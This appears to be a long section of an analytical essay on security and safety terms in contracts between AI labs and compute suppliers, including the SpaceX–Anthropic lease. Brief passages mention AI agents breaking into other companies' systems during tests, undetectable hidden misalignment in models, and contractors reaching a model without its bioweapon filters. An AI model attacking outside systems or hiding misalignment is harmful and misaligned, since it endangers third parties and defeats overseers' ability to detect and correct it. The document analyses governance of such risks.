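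Experiments are better at identifying causes, because the experimenter decides who gets a contract. But most used small sums and contracts that covered one simple act, whereas a compute agreement contains many duties and attaches penalties to only some of them. Both sides may be right about different clauses of the same contract. A clause that defines "promptly" can prevent a quarrel, while a fine for every incident can discourage reporting.

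### Braiding

Gilson and colleagues studied companies that work together on something neither side can specify in advance, such as a new drug. These companies often sign a binding contract that sets out how they will exchange information and make decisions but leaves the result open. Gilson and colleagues call this "braiding" because the formal terms produce the information that informal cooperation needs.

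Their main example is a 1997 agreement between Pharmacopeia, a small drug-discovery company, and the large drug maker Bristol-Myers Squibb. Each company appointed three members to a research committee that met quarterly. Neither company promised to find a drug, but both had to report their progress every quarter, open their laboratories to each other and allow inspection of their data. The committee's decisions had to be unanimous, and any disagreement went to senior vice presidents and then, if necessary, to the two chief executives. If the chief executives could not resolve it, Bristol-Myers Squibb could end its funding by paying a termination fee.

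Unanimity lets a sceptical member ask for more evidence before agreeing. Members also have a reason not to be stubborn, because they would have to explain any deadlock to an impatient boss. As the companies work together, each learns how able and cooperative the other is, and a replacement would have to learn this from the beginning. Each company therefore has more to lose by cheating.

Gilson and colleagues want courts to punish only blatant misconduct in such agreements, such as refusing to cooperate at all or secretly giving a partner's information to a competitor. A company that merely puts too little effort into the research would face informal consequences, such as its partner ending the relationship. They call these light penalties "low-powered" and argue that they avoid the damage heavy penalties do to trust.

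Braiding suits some of the needs of labs and suppliers well. Neither company can list the security measures it will want in 2036, but both can specify who must tell whom about an incident and by when. But the evidence is limited. Gilson and colleagues chose the Pharmacopeia agreement because it shows braiding's features clearly, and they don't present it as typical. Both drug companies stood to gain if the research succeeded, whereas a lab and its supplier may want opposite things after a theft. A joint committee also needs some power over its members, as OpenAI may have found when Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 without the approval of their joint safety board.

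### Contracts as reference points

A contract that leaves the security measures open can also cause resentment. The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore proposed in 2008 that people use a contract as a reference point when they judge what they deserve. If the contract allows several outcomes, each party may expect one close to the best it could get. A disappointed party may then do only the minimum, which Hart and Moore call "shading". For instance, a supplier that feels cheated could meet every deadline in the contract but stop sending the lab its most experienced engineers.

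Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested this idea with 328 students in Zurich. In the main version, buyers chose between a rigid contract with a fixed price and a flexible one with a range of prices. Sellers then competed for the contract in an auction that set the fixed price or the bottom of the range. After the auction, a random draw determined whether the seller's costs were low or high, with an 80% chance of low costs. If costs were high, there was no trade under a rigid contract because the price didn't cover them. A flexible contract let the buyer choose a higher price. The seller then chose normal or low quality. Low quality cost the seller 5 points more and reduced the product's value to the buyer by 40 points, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it.

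The results differed from what buyers would have earned if all the sellers had been selfish, which was an average of 93 points with flexible contracts and 86 with rigid ones.

| Result | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average price when costs were low | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Normal quality when costs were low | 94% | 75% |
| Normal quality when costs were high | No trade | 70% |
| Buyer's average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 |

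Sellers with flexible contracts gave low quality more often, even though they received higher prices. They seemed to accept a low price set by an auction, but not one the buyer had chosen from a range. In another version, Fehr and colleagues cut the top of the range from 140 to 95, the lowest price allowed when costs were high. This left the buyer no choice of price when costs were high, and the rate of normal quality rose from 70% to 95%. *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?* reports that the effect survived in a later experiment that allowed both informal agreements and renegotiation.

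These results favour fixed duties when circumstances rarely change. Based on buyers' average profits in each situation, and assuming the same behaviour, buyers would have done better with rigid contracts until the chance of high costs reached about 48%. Over a ten-year compute agreement, some change will almost certainly make a fixed security rule unsuitable. Competition may also do less to make a compute contract seem fair than it did in the experiment. When a random draw replaced the auction, the rate of normal quality under rigid contracts fell from 94% to 84%, and rigid contracts were no longer significantly more profitable. A lab that accepted harsh terms during a chip shortage might resent them even if they were clear.

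### Guiding principles

Frydlinger and Hart (2024), in *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, propose writing principles into the contract to narrow such disagreements. This is a type of formal relational contract, which puts the spirit of the relationship into a signed document. They focus on loyalty, which means treating the other party's interests as comparable to one's own, and equity, which means sharing resources and risks in proportion. In their main example, a health authority hires a group of doctors to treat hospital patients. Family doctors then stop treating their own patients in hospital, so the group has more work than planned. The contract doesn't say who should bear the cost, but the principles give both sides a basis for discussing it.

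In an invented example of the model, a cloud provider discovers a flaw in its shared hardware that its contract with a lab doesn't cover. Moving all of the lab's work to separate machines would cost the provider $10 million and save the lab $20 million. If the provider moves a share *g* of the work, the cost and savings scale in proportion. Compared with its own worst outcome, the provider gains $10(1 − *g*) million and the lab gains $20*g* million.

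Let *w* be the weight that each company gives the other's interests when deciding what is fair. In one version of the model, each company thinks the fair share is the one that maximises

(1 − *w*) × √(own gain) + *w* × √(other company's gain)

With *w* = 0, the provider thinks it should move nothing and the lab thinks it should move everything. Frydlinger and Hart assume the lab will not pay for a concession it already feels entitled to, so the companies make no deal. The provider moves the share it considers fair, and the lab retaliates if that is less than it expected. Suppose the retaliation costs the provider 40 cents for each dollar of the lab's disappointment. The total loss is this cost plus the net savings the companies miss when the provider moves less than everything.

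| Weight on the other company's interests (*w*) | Share the provider moves | Share the lab expects | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | $18.0 million |
| 1/3 | 33% | 89% | $11.1 million |
| 0.4 | 47% | 82% | $8.1 million |
| 1/2 | 67% | 67% | $3.3 million |

When the weights are equal, the companies agree on what is fair and the lab doesn't retaliate. Some loss remains because both also care about an even division, so they don't move everything.

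Frydlinger and Hart assume that written principles increase *w*, and the calculation depends on that assumption. The evidence for it is limited. *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness*, an early version of the work, offers case studies and interviews in support, but these cannot show what would have happened without the principles. Frydlinger has also helped develop the approach in practice, so he has experience of it but also a reason to favor it. Even if two negotiators sincerely adopt a principle of loyalty, the managers who replace them may see it as a formality.

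### A missing drive: an illustration

The companies in this example are invented. A lab and a cloud provider sign a contract with four terms on security:

- A joint security committee has three members from each company and makes unanimous decisions.
- Either company must tell the other about a suspected theft or break-in within 24 hours.
- The provider must keep door records and administrator logins for the lab's machines for a year, and hand them over within six hours of a request.
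- Any disagreement in the committee goes to the two heads of security after one day, and to the chief executives two days later.

The committee agrees on the security measures, which aren't listed in the contract, and can change them at any time. A company that sends a notice or record late pays a small fee. If a company deliberately conceals something, the other can end the contract.

On a Monday, the provider's staff notice that a drive they replaced on Saturday is missing from the list of shredded drives. The drive came from a server that ran the lab's newest model. Someone may have stolen it, or a technician may have forgotten to scan it.

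The contract gives the provider until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to notify the lab, but the provider sends the drive's serial number and the time of the replacement at 5 p.m. on Monday. The lab finds that the drive held an encrypted copy of the model's weights, so a thief would also need the key. It asks for the weekend's records, and by 11 p.m. it can see that the technician who replaced the drive also logged in to the server that held the key. Neither company could have seen the danger alone, because the provider didn't know what was on the drive and the lab didn't know who had been in the building. The provider suspends the technician's access, and the lab changes the key, which protects future copies of the weights but not the one on the missing drive.

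The committee meets on Tuesday. The lab wants one of its employees present whenever anyone enters the hall, but the provider objects that broken machines would then wait days for repair. On Wednesday the heads of security can't agree either. On Friday the chief executives agree that two of the provider's employees must be present instead, and that the shredder will be moved into the hall. If the missing drive turns up in a storeroom a month later, the lab will have learned that its supplier reports problems early. If it doesn't, the lab can't recover the weights, but investigators will have the records.

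With only an informal agreement, the lab might hear sooner. If the provider's head of security has promised to call whenever something looks wrong, she might phone at 9:15 a.m. on Monday, almost eight hours before the notice in the first version. But suppose she changed jobs in the spring. Her successor orders a recount before alarming a customer, and calls on Thursday. The lab asks for the records of administrator logins, and the provider's lawyers refuse because the records include other customers.

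The lab can't tell whether the provider's lawyers are being careful or hiding something, so it stops telling the provider which machines hold its newest model. The provider takes this as an accusation and sends shorter answers, which make the lab more suspicious. Gilson and colleagues describe this kind of spiral, in which one company mistakes an innocent act for cheating and retaliates, and the other retaliates in turn. The provider has a strong reason to keep the lab's business, but the two companies never agreed on what the provider had to do to keep its promise.

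Under the written version, a provider that would once have called within minutes might start to treat 24 hours as the normal wait, much as the parents treated the fine as a price. To prevent this, the contract could require notice as soon as anyone suspects a theft, with 24 hours as the limit, and the committee could review the actual times every month. A thief could also return during the three days of argument over who may enter the hall. The contract could set a temporary rule, such as two people at every visit, that applies from the first notice until the committee agrees on something else.

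## How unequal bargaining power changes the arrangement

In the example of the missing drive, the lab and the cloud provider argued until Friday, then compromised because each needed the other. If other customers had been waiting for the same machines, the provider's chief executive could have rejected the two-person rule and waited for the lab to drop the subject.

Bargaining power of this kind comes from a company's outside option, which is what it would get if the relationship ended and it dealt with someone else. The company with the better outside option loses less if talks fail, so it can ask for more and refuse more of the other's requests.

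### Who has more to lose

As derived earlier, a company keeps an informal promise if the gain from breaking it is no greater than the value of the future business at risk. With a discount factor of 0.99 a month, a company will forgo a gain of up to 99 times what it would lose each month if the relationship ended. That monthly loss depends on the company's outside options. In the invented figures below, the two companies would lose a combined $32 million a month in every case, but the split between them varies.

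| State of the market | Supplier's monthly loss | Lab's monthly loss | Largest temptation the supplier resists | Largest temptation the lab resists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of chips | $2 million | $30 million | $198 million | $2.97 billion |
| Balanced | $16 million | $16 million | $1.58 billion | $1.58 billion |
| Glut of chips | $30 million | $2 million | $2.97 billion | $198 million |

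The first row gives figures for the shortage described earlier, in which the supplier can easily replace the lab but the lab can't find another supplier. The supplier can therefore expect an honest warning before a hazardous test, but the lab can't count on the supplier to report an intruder promptly if doing so would be expensive.

The lab could pay an extra $14 million a month, which would bring both companies to the middle row, or it could ask for an enforceable clause. The lab most needs the supplier's promises in writing, but a supplier with better alternatives can most easily refuse.

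### Hold-up

Outside options can also change after the companies sign. In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) give the example of a publisher that rents a printing press for $5,500 a day. The owner spends $1,500 a day running the press, and the other $4,000 goes towards recovering its investment. The only other interested publisher would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can cut its payment to just over $3,500 and the owner will still accept, because that is the best offer left. The owner loses almost $2,000 a day that it had counted on when it bought the press. Economists call this hold-up, where one party extracts better terms because the other has already committed itself and become dependent.

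A lab loses bargaining power once its engineers have tuned a model to one supplier's chips. Suppose switching suppliers would cost the lab $300 million in work and delay, and it then asks for detailed records of who has logged in to its machines. Providing the records costs the supplier $5 million, but it could charge almost $300 million for them. A year earlier, when several suppliers wanted the order, the lab might have got the records for little more than $5 million. Labs therefore do better to settle security terms before they commit to a supplier.

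Suppliers can also be the weaker party. A neocloud that borrows heavily to build a data centre for one lab depends on that lab's rent, and the lab could use this dependence to demand a discount or avoid answering awkward questions about its tests. Take-or-pay clauses protect the supplier's income but don't make the lab answer those questions.

Klein and colleagues expected companies to avoid hold-up, in which one company exploits another's dependence on it, by merging or signing long-term contracts. Their best-known case was the car maker General Motors (GM), which bought its supplier Fisher Body in 1926. They argued that Fisher had exploited GM's dependence on it for car bodies, but Ronald Coase re-examined the history in 2000 and concluded that it had not. The case is therefore poor evidence of how often hold-up occurs, but the logic still applies to compute. Long contracts fix the price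 and the number of machines, so hold-up is likely to concern matters the contract leaves open, which often include safety.

### What dependence did to car makers

*Dependence Asymmetry and Joint Dependence in Interorganizational Relationships* (Gulati and Sytch, 2007) distinguishes two features of dependence. Joint dependence is how much the two companies need each other in total, and dependence asymmetry is how much more one needs the other. In the table above, joint dependence is the same in all three rows while asymmetry varies.

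A study of Ford and Chrysler's component purchases, based on survey data, found that relationships worked better for the manufacturer when it and the supplier depended heavily on each other, partly because they did more work together and exchanged better information. Manufacturers got no similar benefit when the supplier needed them more than they needed it. This suggests that a lab and a supplier that depend heavily on each other will share safety information better than a pair in which only one depends on the other. But the study measured success only from the manufacturer's side, and it could not assign companies to different levels of dependence, so it can't establish that dependence caused the better results. The findings may also apply less well to AI because several compute suppliers sell rival AI models, whereas few component makers sell cars.

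A powerful buyer can also choose how to use its position. *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014) compares GM with Toyota, both of which were far larger than most of their suppliers. GM traditionally wrote detailed specifications, invited bids and gave short contracts to the lowest bidder. Toyota kept suppliers for many years, involved them in design and expected them to be open about their costs and problems. Suppliers could be open because they believed Toyota would not use what it learned to force them out.

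GM found this difficult to copy. In the early 1990s its purchasing chief, José Ignacio López, reopened existing contracts to demand lower prices, and suppliers complained that GM had shown their designs to competitors. A supplier treated this way keeps its best ideas and worst problems to itself. Helper and Henderson argue that GM's weak informal agreements with suppliers and workers contributed to its decline, though a history of two companies can't separate the effect of those agreements from that of GM's other troubles, such as its pension and health-care costs.

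A lab that rents compute from a small neocloud can get it to agree to daily security reports because the lab has more bargaining power. But if the lab uses each fault the neocloud admits to reduce the rent, the neocloud will soon stop reporting faults.

### SpaceX and Anthropic

The agreement between SpaceX and Anthropic shows how quickly the balance of bargaining power can change. On 12 February 2026 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" and told the company to fix it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. That month SpaceX merged with xAI, Musk's frontier lab. On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that xAI had built to train its Grok models.

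*Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) collects the posts in which Musk explained his change of mind. He wrote that he had spent much of the previous week with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they make sure Claude is good for humanity, and that they had impressed him. After that he was content to lease the building, since SpaceX had already moved its own training to the newer Colossus 2.

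Musk's meetings with Anthropic staff were a kind of informal safety check, and he may have learned something from them. But Anthropic badly needed computing capacity, so its staff had a strong reason to make a good impression. *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reports a commercial explanation from analysts, who said SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public and wanted a famous AI customer.

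Musk added that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The press release did not mention this right, and Roytburg could not determine whether it was in the contract. Neither company has since confirmed that it is. Willison, a software developer, presumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

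Anthropic had poor alternatives to the SpaceX deal in May. Amazon and Google reportedly could not bring new capacity online fast enough to keep up with demand for Claude, according to The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX’s Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic raised its customers' usage limits as soon as it secured the deal.

SpaceX's own alternatives are harder to judge. On 29 May, SEC staff asked whether it had considered publishing the Anthropic agreements, since companies must file any contract on which their business substantially depends. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes SpaceX's reply of 1 June, which said that the capacity could "easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage, or used for SpaceX's own models. SpaceX also pointed out that either company could leave on 90 days' notice. On this account, SpaceX would have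 lost very little if the arrangement had ended.

SpaceX did not have to publish a contract it could easily replace, so it had a reason to play down its dependence. Some evidence supports its claim. Within weeks it announced that Google would rent about 110,000 chips, and a smaller developer, Reflection AI, also signed up. But *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of link delays and mismatched chips. Renting the building to someone else would therefore have been easier than using it for Grok. Because the agreements stayed private, outsiders still can't check whether they include the right that Musk described.

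The terms changed considerably over the next few months. The table follows the filings as Cape Fear Advisors sets them out.

| | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total if the agreements run their full term | About $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| When either company may first give notice | About August 2026 | January and March 2027 |
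| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days |
| Earliest end | Early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 |

Anthropic expects to start paying the higher fee in December, when SpaceX is due to have delivered all the capacity. The amendment Anthropic filed on 10 November repeats the October terms, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*.

The amended deal leaves both companies with more to lose. One customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, or about $1.7 billion a month. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, citing a source familiar with the matter. SpaceX's AI division made an operating profit of $431 million that quarter, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. If the customer had left and the machines had stood empty for a month, the division would almost certainly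 have made a loss.

The machines would also be harder to redeploy now than in June. Anthropic will pay $3.1 billion a month, almost three times as much as Google and Reflection together. Few other companies could take over a rental of that size within 90 days, though several smaller customers might share it.

SpaceX could use more of the chips itself, but it would give up the rent on them. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that Musk has sidelined some internal projects and warned engineers that wasting chips is a firing offence.

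Future orders may make the companies more dependent on each other. On 18 November Musk said Anthropic had told him that it would most probably want another 10 gigawatts of computing capacity from SpaceX, about four and a half times what SpaceX aimed to have by the end of October. Neither company has announced such an order, and Musk benefits if investors expect one. But if SpaceX expects the order, it has a much stronger reason to treat Anthropic well than its contracts alone provide.

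### An exit right that needs no reason

Either company can use the 90-day clause to end the arrangement without giving a reason. If SpaceX decided that Claude was harming humanity, it could send a letter and take back its machines three months later, without defining harm or proving anything to an arbitrator. Either company can therefore use the clause to enforce an unwritten safety condition that a court could not apply.

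SpaceX could send the same letter because it wanted a higher rent, and Anthropic would have no reliable way to tell a safety decision from a commercial one. Musk has been open about the commercial uses of the clause. He wrote in late May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term, because SpaceX might need the machines back if compute became very scarce. In June he said the deal might end or be renewed at a lower, equal or higher price, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

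The 90-day exit clause appears to be SpaceX's usual practice, not a precaution aimed at Anthropic. Google and Reflection have the same clause, and SpaceX tells investors that its cloud contracts typically last three years and let either side leave on 90 days' notice. This makes a purely commercial purpose more likely, though SpaceX could still use the clause for safety.

Ninety days is also too long to wait in an emergency. A model that was attacking hospitals could continue for three months, and SpaceX can't begin the 90-day period under this clause until January. To act sooner, it would need some other right, such as the power to suspend a customer that breaks its usage rules, which cloud companies commonly reserve. Whether Anthropic's agreements contain such a right is not public.

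The threat of the clause could still influence how Anthropic behaves long before anyone uses it, but a threat works best when the other party knows how to avoid it. Musk thought Claude was evil in February and well-intentioned in May, and Anthropic does not know what would change his mind again. It might therefore try to please him personally instead of making its models safer. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management gave the deal an 80% chance of surviving two years. He told Roytburg that the wording of the provision mattered less than "who's running the provision".

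On 9 July Musk made an informal promise that limits his own power. He wrote that he would never cut Anthropic off "in a way that hurt them badly", according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Chief Elon Musk Says Anthropic Is 'Clear AI Leader'*. He pointed out that Tesla had opened its patents and charging network to rivals and that SpaceX launches competitors' satellites on fair terms. Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) counters that he has also taken OpenAI to court, so his promise has some value but is not enough by itself.

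Because Musk's promise is public, other possible customers would notice if he broke it, and SpaceX wants many more of them. But the wording leaves room for disagreement. Musk also promised a "reasonable off-ramp" if the lease ended, and he might consider three months' notice reasonable, while Anthropic might be badly hurt by having to replace $3.1 billion a month of computing in that time.

Begeek suggests that, during the lease, SpaceX's engineers could also learn how to build and maintain data centres for a fast-growing lab. Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data under the agreement, but the ownership clause does not prevent a rival from learning from what it observes.

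### Other balances of power

SpaceX is an unusual supplier because one man controls it and talks about its customers in public. Elsewhere, the companies that can ask for safety measures are often not the ones that can refuse them.

| Relationship | Who could more easily do without the other | Who can ask for safety measures | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and its investors Google and Amazon | The cloud companies, but at a high cost | Both | Both, for requests that are costly |
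| Google as a customer of SpaceX | Google | Google | Either |
| Nvidia and the buyers of its chips | Nvidia, while chips are scarce | Nvidia; very large buyers | Nvidia |
| Reflection and SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX |
| A large lab and a new neocloud | The lab | The lab | The lab |

Google and Amazon could give scarce computing capacity to their own AI teams instead of to Anthropic. The lab warns investors that cloud companies may favour their own competing products, including in access to it, according to NDTV Profit. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes another passage, in which the lab says it competes for compute with companies that have "significantly greater financial resources than us". Pressing a cloud company for intrusive security measures is therefore risky for Anthropic when it also wants that company's next batch of chips.

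But if Google denied Anthropic machines, it would damage a customer, a product it resells and its own investment. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the International Monetary Fund worries about the same ties. If AI earned less than expected, share prices would fall at the same time as debts became harder to repay and promised revenue failed to arrive. These ties give Google and Amazon a good reason to listen when Anthropic asks for better protection of its weights.

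Google and Amazon have to make their own safety requests to Anthropic as suppliers, because their shares carry no vote on ordinary matters. The founders will hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on those matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A cloud company can ask for warning of hazardous tests and hint that its cooperation on the next order depends on the answer. A threat to cut the lab off altogether would be less believable.

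Google is in a stronger position when it rents from SpaceX, because it designs chips and runs its own cloud. If SpaceX has not delivered the promised number of chips by 30 September, and still has not after a month's grace, Google may end the agreement immediately or keep the chips it has and pay proportionately less, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Lands Multi-Year Google Cloud Deal*. Anthropic may have a similar clause that has not been published. Google could ask for an equally precise remedy if SpaceX failed to keep two people in the room, and could move its work to its own cloud if SpaceX refused.

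Nvidia's power comes from deciding who receives scarce chips first. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, said in 2024 that he and Elon Musk had taken Nvidia's chief executive to dinner and begged him for more chips. If buyers that large have to beg, a single lab can't expect to dictate how quickly Nvidia repairs a security flaw in its chips. A cloud company that buys for dozens of customers has a better chance of influencing this, especially if it can threaten to use its own chips instead.

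Nvidia could in theory reserve its newest chips for data centres that meet a security standard, so buyers would have to comply or wait. But Nvidia has little commercial reason to turn good customers away, and customers that felt badly treated would have another reason to switch to Google's TPUs or AMD's chips.

CNA's *AI startup Reflection signs computing power deal with SpaceX* cites a CNBC report that Reflection pays SpaceX $150 million a month and that either side can leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months. An exit would hurt Reflection more. SpaceX would lose revenue equal to about a twentieth of what Anthropic will pay it, while Reflection might lose the machines it uses to train its next model. SpaceX therefore has little reason to agree if Reflection asks for extra guards, but Reflection would find it hard to refuse if SpaceX asked to see its safety tests.

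A new neocloud with one large customer is in the opposite position. Its lenders may be willing to finance it only because a well-known lab has signed up. The lab can insist on background checks, locked cages and daily reports, but the neocloud would find it very hard to act against the lab. If its staff saw the lab's agents attacking other companies, disconnecting the agents might put the neocloud out of business.

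### Protection from several suppliers

A lab can improve its outside option by renting from several companies. Suppose five suppliers each provide a fifth of its computing. If one leaves or makes an unreasonable demand, the lab keeps 80% of its capacity, and the other four could make up the rest by each providing 25% more. They would be glad to do this in a glut, but in a shortage they may have nothing to spare, leaving the lab without a fifth of its computing when it is most likely to be short already.

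Anthropic's Claude models run on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, so the lab can move some work between suppliers more easily than a lab that has used only one type of chip. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic has also started to lease chips directly and place them in data centres that other companies run for it, a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct. With separate agreements for the building and the chips, Anthropic would not necessarily lose the chips in a dispute with the building's operator, although the building's technicians would still have physical access to the machines.

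A lab with several suppliers can still depend heavily on one of them, because some contracts are much larger than others. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years, an average of $11 billion a year. It will pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, more than three times as much. Payments to Amazon may exceed the minimum and may vary from year to year, but a sudden exit by SpaceX would leave a large gap. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google's cloud business, expected Anthropic to have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead.

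Dividing the work among suppliers also weakens the lab's informal leverage over each one. In the earlier example, a single supplier that earns an extra $20 million a month from the lab will pass up a gain of up to $1.98 billion from cheating. If five suppliers share the business, each has only $4 million a month to lose and will pass up no more than $396 million. A supplier that could gain $500 million by studying the lab's weights would therefore leave them alone if it had all the business, but not if it had a fifth of it.

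A lab's only supplier may not believe that the lab would ever leave, because the lab would have to switch off its models. If a lab has five suppliers, each knows that the lab could manage without it. Toyota has often handled this problem by keeping two or three suppliers for a type of part and giving more of the work on the next car model to the one that performed best. A lab could likewise give more work to suppliers with better security. It might keep its most valuable model with the two suppliers it trusts most and use the others for older models and ordinary processing, which would also limit the number of places where someone could steal the newest weights.

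### A check on labs or unaccountable power

Some people will welcome powerful suppliers. A lab racing its rivals may take risks it would otherwise avoid, and an outside company that controls the machines can refuse to support them without waiting for a new law. The lab has to take that refusal seriously. Heim and colleagues want compute providers to be able to restrict customers for this reason, although in their scheme the law sets the duties. In 2026, AI agents broke into other companies' systems during tests, and a supplier able to insist on better barriers might have prevented some of those incidents.

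Critics answer that this kind of private power has no rules. A regulator usually has to publish its standard, give reasons and face an appeal, but a supplier with a 90-day exit does not. The supplier may also have a different idea of safety from everyone else. In February, Musk told Anthropic to fix Claude because, he said, it was biased against white and Asian people, heterosexuals and men. As a supplier, he could repeat that demand and give notice if Anthropic refused, and Anthropic could not ask a court whether the demand had anything to do with harming humanity.

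The incentives of a supplier like SpaceX fit the critics' view better than the optimists'. SpaceX would lose the most by disconnecting its largest customer, which also has the most capable and possibly the most dangerous models. It would lose little by disconnecting Reflection, but Reflection is less likely to build something that threatens many people. Because SpaceX sells Grok, it might be most tempted to act when Claude was winning customers from it, whether or not Claude was dangerous. A supplier is a better check on a lab when it has many customers, no rival model and written criteria for disconnecting customers, but most of the largest suppliers have rival models.

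A contract could make a supplier's power to cut off compute harder to abuse by setting different rules for commercial exits and safety suspensions. The supplier would have to give long notice to end the contract for commercial reasons, but could suspend dangerous work within hours. After a safety suspension, it would have to give its reasons to an agreed expert and leave the machines idle, without collecting rent, until the expert decided. SpaceX collects $3.1 billion a month in rent, so it would lose $6.2 billion if a false alarm lasted two months. It would therefore have little reason to suspend work just to raise the price or free chips for Grok.

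The same rule would make SpaceX hesitate to suspend service when the danger is real. The companies could reduce this problem by letting the supplier charge half the rent during a suspension, or by requiring the expert to decide within a week, which would limit the supplier's loss to about $700 million. A lab with the alternatives Anthropic had in May 2026 might not have been able to get such terms. Anthropic would have had a better chance in October, when it was offering to more than double its monthly payments.

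## Safety properties that the other side cannot verify

An agreed expert could decide whether a supplier was right to suspend a lab's work, but only if somebody could show the expert what had happened. Nobody could do that for some of the most important promises between labs and suppliers. A supplier can promise that its staff won't copy a lab's model weights, and a lab can promise that its model is safe, but in both cases the other company may never find out whether the promise was kept.

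### Who can find out

A missed deadline for reporting an incident is easy to prove, but poor cooperation during the incident is not. A supplier could answer every question the lab asks, but slowly and in as few words as possible. The lab's engineers would know that the supplier was obstructing them, yet each answer might look reasonable to an arbitrator.

If someone copies a model's weights without leaving a trace, the thief knows about the theft, but neither the lab nor an arbitrator has any evidence to examine. Even the lab that trained a model may not know whether it is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its developers intend, including when nobody is testing it.

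| Who can tell that a promise failed | Examples | What can support the promise |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider, such as an arbitrator | A missed notice deadline; a refusal to admit auditors | A contract |
| Only the other company | Poor cooperation in an incident; a warning that omits the important part | The value of future business |
| Neither | Undetected copying of weights; a model's hidden misalignment | Personal honesty, and whatever makes a failure more likely to come to light |

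New information can move a failure from the bottom row to a higher one. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, which hire people to prepare training data, had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Nobody took model weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it had depended on an outsider to discover the misuse.

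### When a breach may go unnoticed

The condition for keeping an informal promise assumed that the lab always discovers a breach. Let *p* be the probability that it does. The provider gains *c* for certain by cheating but loses the lab's future business only with probability *p*, so it keeps its promise if

*c* ≤ *p* × (*d*/(1 − *d*)) × (*v* − *u*)

As before, *d* is the monthly discount factor and *v* − *u* is the monthly profit the provider would lose if the lab left. If *d* is 0.99 and *v* − *u* is $20 million, the lab's departure would cost the provider $1.98 billion. A provider that could gain $50 million by cheating will keep its promise only if *p* is at least $50 million ÷ $1.98 billion, or about 2.5%.

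| Probability that the lab discovers the breach | Largest gain from cheating that the promise can withstand |
|---|---|
| 100% | $1.98 billion |
| 50% | $990 million |
| 10% | $198 million |
| 2.5% | $49.5 million |
| 0.1% | $1.98 million |
| 0% | Nothing |

A small chance of detection is enough to enforce many everyday duties. A provider that would save $3 million by ignoring the two-person rule has a reason to follow it if the chance of detection, *p*, is above 0.15%. If the lab sends an inspector on one random day each month, even a one-day lapse has about a 3% chance of coinciding with the visit, twenty times the probability required.

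Stealing model weights offers a provider a large gain with a small chance of detection. To deter a provider that could gain $500 million, *p* would have to be about 25%. As *p* approaches zero, so does the largest gain the provider would forgo to keep its promise, however much it values the lab's business. If the lab doubled the provider's profit, every limit in the table except the last would double.

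A thief can also be caught long after the theft. If there is a 1% chance each month that the stolen copy surfaces and the lab traces it to the provider, the provider's expected loss is about $995 million in present value, half of what it would be if the lab always discovered the theft within a month. But if the provider studies the weights for a year and then deletes them, the expected loss is only about $213 million. The prospect of losing business is therefore a stronger deterrent for a thief who has to keep or sell the copy than for a rival who only wants to learn from it.

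### False alarms

A lab could catch more thefts by treating every strange event as a theft, but strange events happen at honest suppliers too. A backup can look like someone copying the weights, and a broken sensor can show a closed door as open. If the lab leaves a supplier whenever it sees such a sign, it will eventually leave an honest one.

Let *f* be the monthly probability that an honest provider looks guilty, and let *p* now be the probability that a cheating provider looks guilty. Cheating increases the chance of losing the lab by only *p* − *f*. The relationship is also worth less to the provider, because a false alarm could end it in any month. The condition becomes

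*c* ≤ *d*(*p* − *f*)(*v* − *u*) / (1 − *d*(1 − *f*))

The table uses the same *d* and monthly profit, and assumes that a cheating provider looks guilty half the time.

| Monthly chance of a false alarm | Average time until the lab leaves an honest provider | Largest gain from cheating that the promise can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never | $990 million |
| 1% | 100 months | $488 million |
| 5% | 20 months | $150 million |
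| 10% | 10 months | $73 million |
| 25% | 4 months | $19 million |
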